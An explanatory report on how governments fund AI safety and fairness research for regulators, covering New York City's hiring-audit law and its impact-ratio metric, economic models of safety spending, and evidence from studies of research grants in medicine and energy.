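# Public funding of AI safety and fairness research for regulators

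## What research regulators need and how governments pay for it

Governments have started to require that AI systems be safe, reliable and fair, and to give public bodies the job of checking. The systems range from software that ranks job applicants to general-purpose models that write text and code. To check them, these bodies need tests, measurements and ways to inspect systems whose makers keep the details private. Some of these methods exist, but others work badly or have not been invented yet. Public funding of AI safety and fairness research for regulators is government money spent on developing the missing methods. This research resembles regulatory science, an older field that develops the tests, standards and tools regulators use to judge products such as medicines.

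A regulator here is a public body with legal power to set, check or enforce rules. An advisory institute tests, publishes and gives advice but has no such power, though it may employ more scientists than a regulator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025) are advisory institutes. A government can fund an excellent institute of this kind and still leave the agency that applies the law with no better tools than before.

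### Safety, reliability and fairness

For a regulator, a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of the most capable systems into deliberate misuse (such as a cyberattack), unintended behaviour by the system, theft of the model or of users' data, and social effects such as addiction. They count errors from unreliable performance as unintended behaviour, so safety and reliability overlap. Reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended, including in untested conditions. For example, a program is unreliable if it reads X-rays well at the hospital that supplied its training data but badly on another hospital's scanner.

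A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups of people, such as the ratio of two groups' selection rates. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of policy documents from the EU, the US and China, found no universally accepted way to put fairness into technical form, so a regulator cannot simply look up the right metric. This is partly because choosing between metrics also means choosing between values. Research can show a regulator what each metric detects and misses, but not which unequal outcome the law should forbid.

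An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Anyone can run one, including the company that built the system. An audit is an examination of a system or developer against stated criteria by someone other than the team that built the system. It usually includes evaluations, and it may also involve reading internal records, interviewing staff and confirming particular claims, such as how much computing power went into training. *FLARE-AI* (2026) ranks evaluations by independence, from first-party (in-house) to second-party (by a contractor) to third-party (by an independent outsider).

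In practice, lawmakers and researchers use the word "audit" loosely. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that laws on both sides of the Atlantic require audits but often don't clearly define them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor.

### One rule followed through three tasks

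Reuel, Soder and colleagues write that regulators need technical knowledge for three tasks: deciding what to regulate, turning that decision into verifiable requirements, and enforcing them. A rule that hiring software must not discriminate involves all three tasks. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which it enacted in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial software.

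The discrimination at issue is disparate impact. Under US law, a practice that looks neutral may be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally, unless the employer has a defence, such as showing that the practice is job-related (National Law Review, *AI-Assisted Hiring Is Here; So Are the Litigation Risks*).

Regulators had to decide which software their rules would cover. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights that output above every other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The department's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also excludes software that searches a bank of résumés for people to approach, because those people have not applied.

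Each of these lines depends on a guess about where the software causes harm. If most recruiters nominally treat a score as one of several equal factors but almost never call anyone who scored low, the rule misses much of the software that matters. A study of how recruiters use scores could have tested the guess before anyone drafted the rule.

No study could have determined how far the city ought to go, though. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required employers to use "reasonable care" to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the company xAI challenged the law on constitutional grounds, a federal court halted enforcement in April 2026, and the governor signed a narrower replacement in May. xAI objected to the duty itself, and better measurement would not have resolved that objection.

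The second task is to turn the principle into a test. "Must not discriminate" gives an auditor nothing to calculate, so the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection put two numbers in its place. A group's selection rate is the number of its members whom the tool moves forward, divided by the number who applied. In the rule's own example, 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, a rate of 40%. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

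impact ratio = (group's selection rate) ÷ (highest selection rate of any group)

If the group selected most often had a rate of 50%, the ratio for Hispanic women would be 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Many tools score applicants without selecting any, so the city needed a different measure for them. Its first proposal compared the groups' mean scores. The final rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither measure reliably detects bias, because neither accounts for the whole distribution of scores.

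A hypothetical case shows how a test based on the median can miss a disparity. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and fifty of each score above the median. Both groups have a rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But the twenty highest scores all belong to men, and the employer interviews only the top twenty. No woman gets an interview, yet the published audit shows no disparity. Means can hide the same problem, because a group with many very high and very low scores can have the same average as a group with middling scores. This is a direct example of research that would help a regulator write a better rule. The research was inexpensive and available some months before enforcement began, but the city kept the median.

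*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rule also does not settle whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or how to interpret the evidence. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says there is no set standard for statistical significance either. This matters when there are few applicants. If four of five men and three of five women advance, the women's ratio is 0.75, and a single applicant accounts for the whole difference.

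Reuel, Soder and colleagues use the Boeing 737 groundings to show how much harm a regulator's technical misunderstanding can do. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, did not fully understand the risks of the flight-control software later implicated in the crashes. The software was treated as low-risk and so escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed.

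New York has struggled most with checking compliance. Employers must publish a summary of a yearly audit by an auditor with no employment tie to, or financial interest in, the employer or the software's vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* reports that employers published only nineteen audits under the law in the first six months. This figure does not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may instead use no such software or have concluded that its software falls outside the definition.

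In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), an unofficial compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city had found one.

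Most of that failure seems to come from weak administration and the law's limits rather than a shortage of science. A department that mishandles complaints needs staff and procedures before it needs a new metric. Even a perfect audit would have limited force here, because the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. Discrimination claims go to a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights. Reuel, Soder and colleagues treat the shortage of technical staff as separate from the shortage of tools, and they cite a 2017 source in which fewer than 1% of new US PhDs in AI went into government.

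Part of the difficulty, however, is a research problem, and it may soon get harder. Auditors need to know each applicant's sex and race to calculate an impact ratio, and the city forbids them to infer either. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, is moving to withdraw its 1978 guidance on hiring tests. Separate proposals would end the related record-keeping duties and the workforce report from which New York takes its racial categories. Together, these changes could remove the main federal requirement to collect applicants' demographic data, though some state and local requirements would remain. A sound method for measuring disparity from incomplete records would then be much more useful to regulators than it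 is today.

### Research for the developer and research for the outsider

Much AI safety research aims to improve AI systems. Alignment research, for example, tries to make them act as their designers and users intend. Developers can build the results into their products, but the results are of little direct use to a regulator, which needs to know whether a product behaves as its developer claims.

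Research on that second problem is called technical AI governance, meaning technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, distinguish it from safety and alignment research because it does not aim directly at making systems safer. Their list includes reliable evaluations, ways to verify which data went into a model, and ways to give an outside researcher access to a model without exposing it to theft. They warn that many of the tools they list are speculative, and they do not claim that anyone can build them.

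Evaluating a model is harder for outsiders than for its developer, partly because they have less access to it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that developers decide who may examine their models and how. Many rigorous audits require more than typing in questions and reading the answers, and researchers who test a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

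The other is trust. A company's engineers can take the company's own records at face value, and an auditor may have to allow for the possibility that the records are wrong or that someone has doctored them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, in which the auditor takes less and less on the company's word. At the top level the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They judge the upper two levels infeasible at present, both technically and organisationally, and call for research to change that. (Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits, so the proposal comes from people with a stake in it.)

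Research for regulators also serves developers when a test built for an outsider finds a fault that the developer can fix. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then addressed them. Similarly, a vendor that calculates impact ratios for each stage of its own software can see which stage rejects a group disproportionately. Research for developers can also help regulators. If researchers learned to build models that resist malicious modification, developers would have a safer product, and lawmakers could require that resistance, which they cannot sensibly do now. A funder therefore cannot divide projects cleanly between developers and regulators, but it can ask whether someone who lacks the developer's access and does not share its trust in its own records could use the results.

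### The forms of public money

Governments have six main ways to pay for such work.

- Grants to universities: a funding agency announces a call, researchers propose projects, and a panel of experts picks among the proposals. The researchers largely choose the questions.
- Programmes run towards a fixed technical goal: an official sets the target (say, a tool that proves which data trained a model), contracts several teams to reach it, and can drop those that fall behind. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is the best-known user of this form.
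- Research inside a state institute: the government employs the scientists itself and directs their work, as it does at AISI.
- Studies commissioned by a regulator: the agency has a specific question and buys an answer, under a contract that fixes the scope and the deadline.
- Prizes: the government publishes a criterion and pays whoever meets it first or best. Entrants who fail bear their own costs.
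- Computing time: researchers receive hours on large computers in place of cash, which matters where running or training a model costs more than a university group can afford.

A government can share the cost of any of these with a company or a foundation, which is usually called co-funding. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a summary by the European think tank interface of the catalogue by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, recommends combining open funding calls with in-house research at state institutes that goes beyond running evaluations. The recommendations come from researchers in the field, some of whom might apply for the money, and the summary does not compare the results of different forms of funding.

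### What the evidence has to answer

Whether governments should fund this research depends on who would pay otherwise. A published test method is close to a public good, because one regulator can use it without leaving less for the next and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Much of the benefit is therefore a spillover, which goes to people who did not pay for the work. That gives companies a reason to let others pay, but some private funding may still be available. Filippi and colleagues, who criticized New York's metric, worked for Holistic AI, a London company that sells services of this kind.

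What to fund depends on what is holding a regulator back. New York had a flawed metric, open questions about access and data, and a department that overlooked apparent violations. Research would have helped much more with some of these problems than with others. The same money could fund tests for dangerous capabilities, reliability checks or better measures of discrimination, and anyone arguing for one of them has to identify which decision it would change, and by which regulator.

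How governments should fund this research depends on who should choose the questions, who may see inside the AI systems, and who is accountable if the work produces nothing a regulator can use. The answers differ between a university grant, a contract with a deadline and a salaried post in a state institute, and choosing among them requires evidence about what each has produced.

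## The economic case for public funding and its objections

Economists have long had a standard explanation for why useful research goes unfunded. A company pays for research if it expects to earn back more than it spends. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson observed that basic research is often useful in areas where the company does no business, so others collect much of the return. Kenneth Arrow added in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that knowledge is hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what a finding is worth until they have heard it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

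### Spillovers

Suppose a study costs 10. It is worth 4 to the firm that could do it, 2 to each of five rivals who would read the results, and 15 to the public. The total value is 4 + (5 × 2) + 15 = 29, so doing the study would leave society 19 better off. But the firm would spend 10 to gain 4, so it decides not to do the study.

The government could change the firm's mind by paying anything above 6 instead of the full 10, but it cannot observe the firm's own gain of 4, and the firm has a reason to understate it. The six firms could also pay for the study without public money, since it is worth 14 to them together. An equal split would cost each firm about 1.67, which is less than any of them would gain. But each firm would be better off still if the other five paid.

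The economic case for public funding is strongest for results that anyone can use once they are public, such as a better statistic for measuring disparities or a theory of how language models reach their answers. It is weak for work that makes one company's product more reliable, because customers will pay extra for that. It is also weak for tests that fit only one product, because they have few spillovers.

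Spillovers also depend on publication. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson conceded that one major point of his old paper had turned out not to be fully true, because people have patented some results of basic research. He thought such results belonged in the public domain, because nobody can predict which inventions they will make possible. A government that pays for a test method and lets the grantee patent it, or keep it secret, loses much of what it paid for.

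### Harm to third parties and independent information

Spillovers are a reason to fund almost any science. Two further arguments are more specific to AI.

One argument for public funding is that the harm from AI often falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. A vendor of hiring software sells to employers, and the applicants whom the software wrongly rejects have no say in the purchase. If someone uses a language model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer. The developer considers these losses only to the extent that they lead to lost sales, lawsuits or fines, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. This argument supports funding research on misuse, loss of control and discrimination, but it gives little reason to fund research on faults that users notice and blame on the developer. If a known safeguard would prevent the harm, the government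 can simply require it, so research is worth funding where nobody knows how to prevent or measure the harm.

The other argument is that a regulator needs information that does not come from the firm it regulates. Even if a company paid for a study of its own model's dangers, the regulator couldn't rely on the findings. This argument supports public funding for research on evaluations, audits and ways to verify a developer's claims, even where the company would fund similar work itself. It does not support funding alignment research, which is meant to change the system rather than check it. It also does not justify new research where the regulator could demand the company's records and examine them with existing methods.

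Watney (2023), in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, put an early version of this case to the US Congress. He was co-head of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy research organisation that had recently signed a research partnership with the National Science Foundation, one of the agencies that would distribute the funding. Companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, but Watney argued that public funding was still justified because total spending is a poor guide to which research gets done. He said that companies naturally put more time into commercial applications than into understanding how models make decisions, and that they are inclined to publicise the benchmarks on which their own models look best.

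He proposed four priorities: interpretability (working out how a model produces its outputs), defensive cybersecurity, benchmarks and evaluations, and machine learning that protects private data. He also wanted a public leaderboard for bias, so that companies would compete to do well on an agreed test.

Watney also claimed that "governance is downstream of technological feasibility", meaning that what is technically possible limits the standards a government can set. For example, some techniques can keep a model encrypted during training and use, which would make it much harder to steal. In 2023 these techniques were immature and made systems far less efficient. If research solved these problems, he argued, the government could enforce higher security standards.

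This claim is too strong as a general rule. A government can set a demanding standard first and leave companies to work out how to meet it. Technical knowledge also does not guarantee a better rule, as New York's median-based test showed. The claim holds best for enforcement, because a regulator cannot enforce a requirement that nobody can check.

### How much to spend: the Jones model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) tries to estimate how much spending the economic case justifies for one kind of harm, a one-time chance that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). That would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year for twenty years, if the spending works.

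In the model, a representative person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best division satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

In this equation, s is the share of income spent on reducing risk, and δ is the chance of extinction. V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With deliberately low values (η = 0.01, δ = 1%, V = 180), the right-hand side is 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income.

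For the full calculation Jones needs a curve that connects spending to risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove only a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly. Since nobody has an intuition about α, he asks what fraction ξ of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a full year's GDP on it. His baseline sets both φ and ξ at one half, assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years, and gives no weight to future generations. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, over $13,000 per person, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

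| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% / 2% | 8.3 / 23.2 |
| Money can remove 20% / 80% of the risk | 5.9 / 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% / 80% of the removable risk | 7.2 / 12.5 |
| Value of a life $5 million / $15 million | 8.3 / 20.2 |
| Risk arrives in 5 / 20 years | 16.9 / 10.2 |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5 |

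Spending is below the baseline when it works badly, because the money is better spent on something else, and also when it works very well, because a smaller amount is enough.

The table makes the result look sturdier than it is, because none of these changes is large enough to bring spending to zero. Jones shows that the best amount is zero when approximately

ξ × T × W < 1

where T is the number of years before the risk arrives and W is what people would pay to remove the removable part of it, about 0.6 of a year's GDP in the baseline. With T at ten years, the best spending is therefore zero if ξ is below about one sixth. He also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The average best spending was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was nothing.

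Jones's result depends mostly on the size of the risk and on how well the spending works, and he assumes a range for each instead of estimating it. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. In lecture slides on another of his models, Jones (2025) reports that people might accept either a 33% risk of extinction or one of 2% or less in exchange for faster growth, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them.

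The model supports spending on anything that reduces the risk, which could include guards and inspections as well as research. It has only one decision-maker, so it cannot show that companies would spend too little. Because it counts only deaths, it also cannot help determine how much to spend on fairness.

### What the market pays for: the supply-chain model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, does model companies, and leaves catastrophes out. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots occasionally give customers bad legal advice. The provider chooses how much safety-training data to collect and then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms add data of their own and compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

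c = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty from accidents, k is the firm's own data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data suit each firm's task less well than the firm's own. β determines how quickly more data reduce accidents.

The provider's data make every customer safer, but the provider profits only from the part of that benefit it can recover through fees. When firms pay a flat subscription and still collect some data themselves, the provider collects an amount of data proportional to (φm)^(1/(1−ρ)), where m is the number of firms and φ (unrelated to the φ in Jones's model) is the provider's bargaining power. The amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit is given by the same expression without φ. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider collects a quarter of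 that amount. The shortfall would disappear if φ were 1.

The competing firms, by contrast, generally together invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants an advantage over its rivals.

Tsoy finds that fines, audited minimum standards and subsidies can all raise investment in safety. Fines and audits cut profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies need public money, although the government could recover some of it by taxing the same companies.

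For a regulator, the most important assumption is perfect enforcement. Tsoy assumes a well-designed audit and large enough fines, but many regulators lack a working audit. The subsidy in the model also pays for the provider's training data, not the regulator's tools. Undetected discrimination costs firms in the model nothing, so they have no market incentive to fix it.

### Whose computing power: the compute model

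Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a regulator that can tell an AI company how to divide its computing power. The company can use it to serve customers, to make its models more capable or to make them safer. Extra safety research must therefore come at the expense of customers or of capability research. (Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and reports having checked the output.)

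The chance of catastrophe in any month, if none has happened yet, is

λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

The term h is the risk from spending time at a given level of capability, and k is the risk from each step up. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves every later risk, so knowledge gained earlier reduces more risk.

At full speed, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the chance of catastrophe over 18 months is 75%. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in that period, giving safety a constant 14.8% of computing power lowers the risk to about 58%. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51%.

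Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge longer to build up, but it also delays the finished model and the computing power that its completion releases. It is better to take extra safety compute from customers if they would end up with more than 63.5% of all computing power once that research is finished, and from capability research if they would end up with less.

That threshold depends heavily on assumptions that are hard to test. Capability research can be the cheaper source, whatever happens afterwards, if the value of extra service to customers diminishes faster than Gan assumes or if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure includes free users and internal use.

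The size of the risk reduction rests on a different assumption. Gan takes both the 75% risk and the judgment that a safer regime would lower it to 40% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He treats that regime as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore assumes that safety research works and cannot be evidence for it.

### Crowding out

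Public money may replace private money. If the study in the example were worth 11 to the firm, the firm would do it without a grant, and a grant of 10 would only make its owners richer. If there are too few qualified people, funders can also end up bidding up salaries instead of buying more research.

The reply is that the risk of grants displacing private spending varies with the research. It is high for work that improves a product and lower for tests that might embarrass the company paying for them. Fairness research is a mixed case, since firms that sell audits have a commercial reason to study audit methods, as Holistic AI did in New York. A government can also reduce the risk by paying only part of the cost. In other fields, economists have measured how often grants displace private spending.

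### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so it may speed up the development of the systems that worry people. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this "safety-capability entanglement" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* and note that some safety measures may require advanced capabilities. This entanglement conflicts with the spillover argument, which depends on sharing results widely.

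Gan tests how much this matters by making the regulator choose a fixed rule before it knows how safety research works. Under the assumptions most favourable to redeploying compute to customers, the rule leaves the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advances capabilities would remove that gap, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

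This is a reason to examine projects one by one, not to stop funding them. A statistic that detects discrimination in hiring does little to make a model more powerful. Evaluations are harder to classify because developers can train their models to do well on them, and Watney's leaderboard depends on developers doing that.

### Making companies pay

If AI companies cause the harm, it seems fair that they should pay for the research, and liability is one way to make them. Suppose the 15 that the study is worth to the public consists entirely of harm it would prevent, and that victims can prove their case one time in five. The study then saves the firm 3 in expected damages. With the original 4, that makes 7, so the firm still declines. If better methods let victims prove their case three times in five, the saving rises to 9 and the total to 13, and the firm goes ahead. Public research on measurement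 can therefore strengthen the incentive that liability creates. Liability is still limited, because no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns.

The effect of liability also depends on whether it is new or merely shifted. Tsoy finds that if a government shifts existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety does not change. New liability raises the reward for preventing accidents, but it also lowers investment by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is stronger if safety work can remove most of the new costs.

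A mandate would require companies to spend a set share of their resources on safety, and some researchers have proposed one third of AI research budgets. The regulator would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which Gan acknowledges is difficult, and a company could relabel its existing work as safety research.

A levy avoids that problem, because the government collects the money and chooses the research. Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, should fund safety research. In the worked example, a levy of 10 on the six firms would leave them better off as a group. A levy also answers the objection that taxpayers should not have to pay. For a regulator's purposes it is still public funding, because the companies don't choose what to study.

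### Choosing badly

Governments may fund the wrong projects. Officials can favour fashionable topics, well-connected universities or work that is unlikely to embarrass anyone. A critical history from the Cato Institute (2020) traces US science funding to war rather than to economic reasoning. In its account, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, campaigned for peacetime funding because he feared losing the scientists he had recruited.

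A programme can tolerate some failed projects. In the worked example, a project costs 10 and brings 29 if it succeeds, so a programme breaks even if just over a third of its projects succeed and the rest produce nothing. Research with smaller benefits needs a higher success rate. In Jones's model, bad choices would lower ξ, and no spending is worthwhile if ξ is below about one sixth. Watney suggested putting technical experts from industry on review panels to weed out unworkable proposals. This would help, but it would also give companies more influence over which projects are funded.

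A successful project can also be wasted if the regulator ignores the result, and a larger research budget does not prevent that.

### Free-riding between countries, and funding as a fallback

Countries, like the six firms, are tempted to let others pay. Blomquist and colleagues treat AI safety as a possible global public good that, like a stable climate, benefits every country. But they point out that a powerful state may gain enough from safety to pay for it alone. The United States, for instance, would benefit from reliable tests whether or not smaller countries contributed. They don't recommend a particular policy, and not all the co-authors endorse every point. The term "public good" also fits a published test, which every country can use, better than a test that one government keeps secret. A secret test is what economists call a club good, which many can use but outsiders cannot.

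Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, recommended international funding for alignment research because he saw little political chance for costly safety rules. Writing in March 2025, he argued that the public was paying little attention to AI and that governments feared falling behind their rivals. He considered research cheaper and less partisan. He proposed a Global Alignment Fund and estimated that 1% of public research spending in 11 countries would increase the world's spending on alignment almost tenfold. He thought even failure would be useful because governments would learn that the problem was harder than they had hoped.

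As a fallback, this has a weakness for regulators, because developers may ignore alignment research that is costly to apply if no law obliges them to use it. Tests and verification methods would keep their value better, since a later government could write them into law. Fox's plan also owes its political appeal to its focus on national security, which leaves out discrimination in hiring, lending and other everyday uses. The case for publicly funding fairness research therefore has to rest on other grounds, the strongest of which is the harm to people who never chose the software.

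## What studies of research grants in other fields show

Nobody appears to have published a causal study of grants for AI safety or fairness research, meaning one that estimates what the money changed. The nearest substitute is a set of forecasts by FutureSearch, a forecasting company. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* explains how an AI forecaster took 18 open grant proposals, at three funding levels each, and estimated the chance of a chosen outcome with and without the grant. The forecasts may help a donor choose, but they are guesses about results that do not exist yet.

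Evidence of what research money has actually done comes from other fields, mostly medicine, energy and small technology firms.

### How to separate the money from the people who get it

Funders try to pick the best applicants, who would probably have done well anyway. If grant winners publish twice as much as everyone else, the grant may have caused all, some or none of the difference.

Economists get around this by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity design. Suppose an agency ranks 100 applications and can afford to fund 30. The applications ranked 30 and 31 are nearly equal in merit, but only one gets the money, so a later gap between applicants like these is mostly the effect of the grant. However, the method measures the effect on borderline projects, which may differ from the effect on the best ones. It also compares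 winners with whatever the losers did next, so if the losers found money elsewhere, the grant appears to have less effect.

The other method uses accidental differences in how a budget was split. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels organised by scientific topic score the applications, and institutes organised by disease fund them. Each institute orders applications by their rank within their panel, so two research areas with equally good borderline applications can receive different amounts of funding.

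For example, the cancer institute has five borderline applications on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology, at $2 million each. If luck decided, each area would get $5 million on average, enough to fund half of its applications. In fact cell signalling gets two grants ($4 million), which is $1 million less than that average, and tumour physiology gets three ($6 million), which is $1 million more. These differences have little to do with quality, so researchers can compare what happens in the two areas over the following decades, including work by people who never applied for a grant.

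### Medicine: more patents, few extra papers

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) applies the windfall method to 153,076 NIH grants from 1980 to 2005. It estimates that an extra $10 million for a research area led companies to take out 2.7 more patents in that area, or about one patent for every two or three grants. The count includes related patents that did not cite NIH-funded work, so the total would not have risen if public money had merely replaced private research.

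The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.37 and a 95% range from about zero to 5.4. A second estimate, which drops the windfalls and controls for differences between diseases, sciences and years, is 3.2, with a much narrower range that comfortably excludes zero. However, it depends on those controls removing every other reason why money and patents might rise together. The two estimates are close enough to make complete crowding out unlikely. About half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for.

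*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) reports a much less encouraging result for grants from the same agency. The study covers all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000, successful or not. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7%.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Jacob and Lefgren compared individual scientists, and they suggest that funders compete, so a good scientist whom the NIH turns down often finds funding elsewhere. The NIH's money may therefore have freed up another funder's money for a scientist outside the comparison. Azoulay and colleagues measured whole research areas, so their results could include some of this indirect effect.

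Other studies of individual researchers also find modest effects. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (2022) found that more funding raised the number of papers but had little effect on their quality, as measured by citations. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (2014) compared winners and losers of a Russian competition in medicine and found no effect on articles, citations or doctorates. The paper also pooled its data with studies from four other countries and found a small effect, which it attributed to productive young scientists maturing rather than to the grants.

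### Energy: small first grants and large spillovers

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used the cut-off method on small firms that had applied to the US Department of Energy. A first-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital (from 10% to 19% in a 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*) and increased its patents and revenue. The effects were stronger for firms short of money. Howell thought it unlikely that the award worked as a seal of approval for investors. The US Department of Energy (2019) published her analysis of its renewable and fossil energy programmes, with rankings from 1995 to 2013.

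The larger second-stage grants did much worse than the first-stage ones. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell reports that they had no measurable effect except a small one on patents. Almost 40% of first-stage winners didn't apply for the second stage, and those who did tended to be the weaker prospects. The people running a programme that gives most of its money to previous winners could easily miss such a weak effect, because the winners would have plenty of output to show.

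Howell's comparison leaves out spillovers to other firms, which Myers and Lanahan (2022) tried to include in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*. Some US states automatically top up federal small-business grants, so two technologies can receive the same federal amount while one gets extra state money. Myers and Lanahan compared such technologies and estimated that for every patent by a grant recipient, others produced three more. About 60% of these spillovers stayed in the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from those the department had targeted.

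That last finding is awkward for a regulator, who usually needs one particular thing. An earlier version of the research, in the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, gives the cost per additional patent under different counting rules:

| Patents counted | Closely matched to the funded topic | Loosely matched |
|---|---|---|
| Grant recipients only | $3.5 million | $1.05 million |
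| All US firms | $2.3 million | $0.3 million |

A patent only loosely related to what the department had asked for cost $0.3 million in public money, but one close to the request cost nearly eight times as much (range $1.4 million to $6.3 million). Firms outside the winners' home states also tended to cut back their own work on the targeted technologies. If the same is true of research for regulators, a funder that wants a working test for one specific hazard should expect to pay far more than the average cost across all useful by-products.

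### How the grants are awarded

In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues studied whether a funder should say exactly what it wants. They used a natural experiment in which the US Air Force ran two kinds of small-business competition at the same time. Conventional calls specified the technology tightly, and open calls let firms suggest ideas. Using cut-offs within each competition, they found that open awards led to more adoption of new technology, measured by defence contracts from outside the small-business programme.

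A later contract is good evidence that somebody wanted the result enough to pay for it. But the Air Force can buy almost anything that turns out to be useful, whereas a regulator can only use methods that fit its legal powers. A call for AI research could perhaps state the decision the regulator has to make and leave the method open. Nobody seems to have tested the two kinds of call side by side for a regulator.

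*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) used a survey experiment to ask researchers which research strategies they would choose if given hypothetical grants with randomised amounts and durations. This avoids a common bias in counts of output, which miss failed projects, but stated plans may differ from what researchers do with real money.

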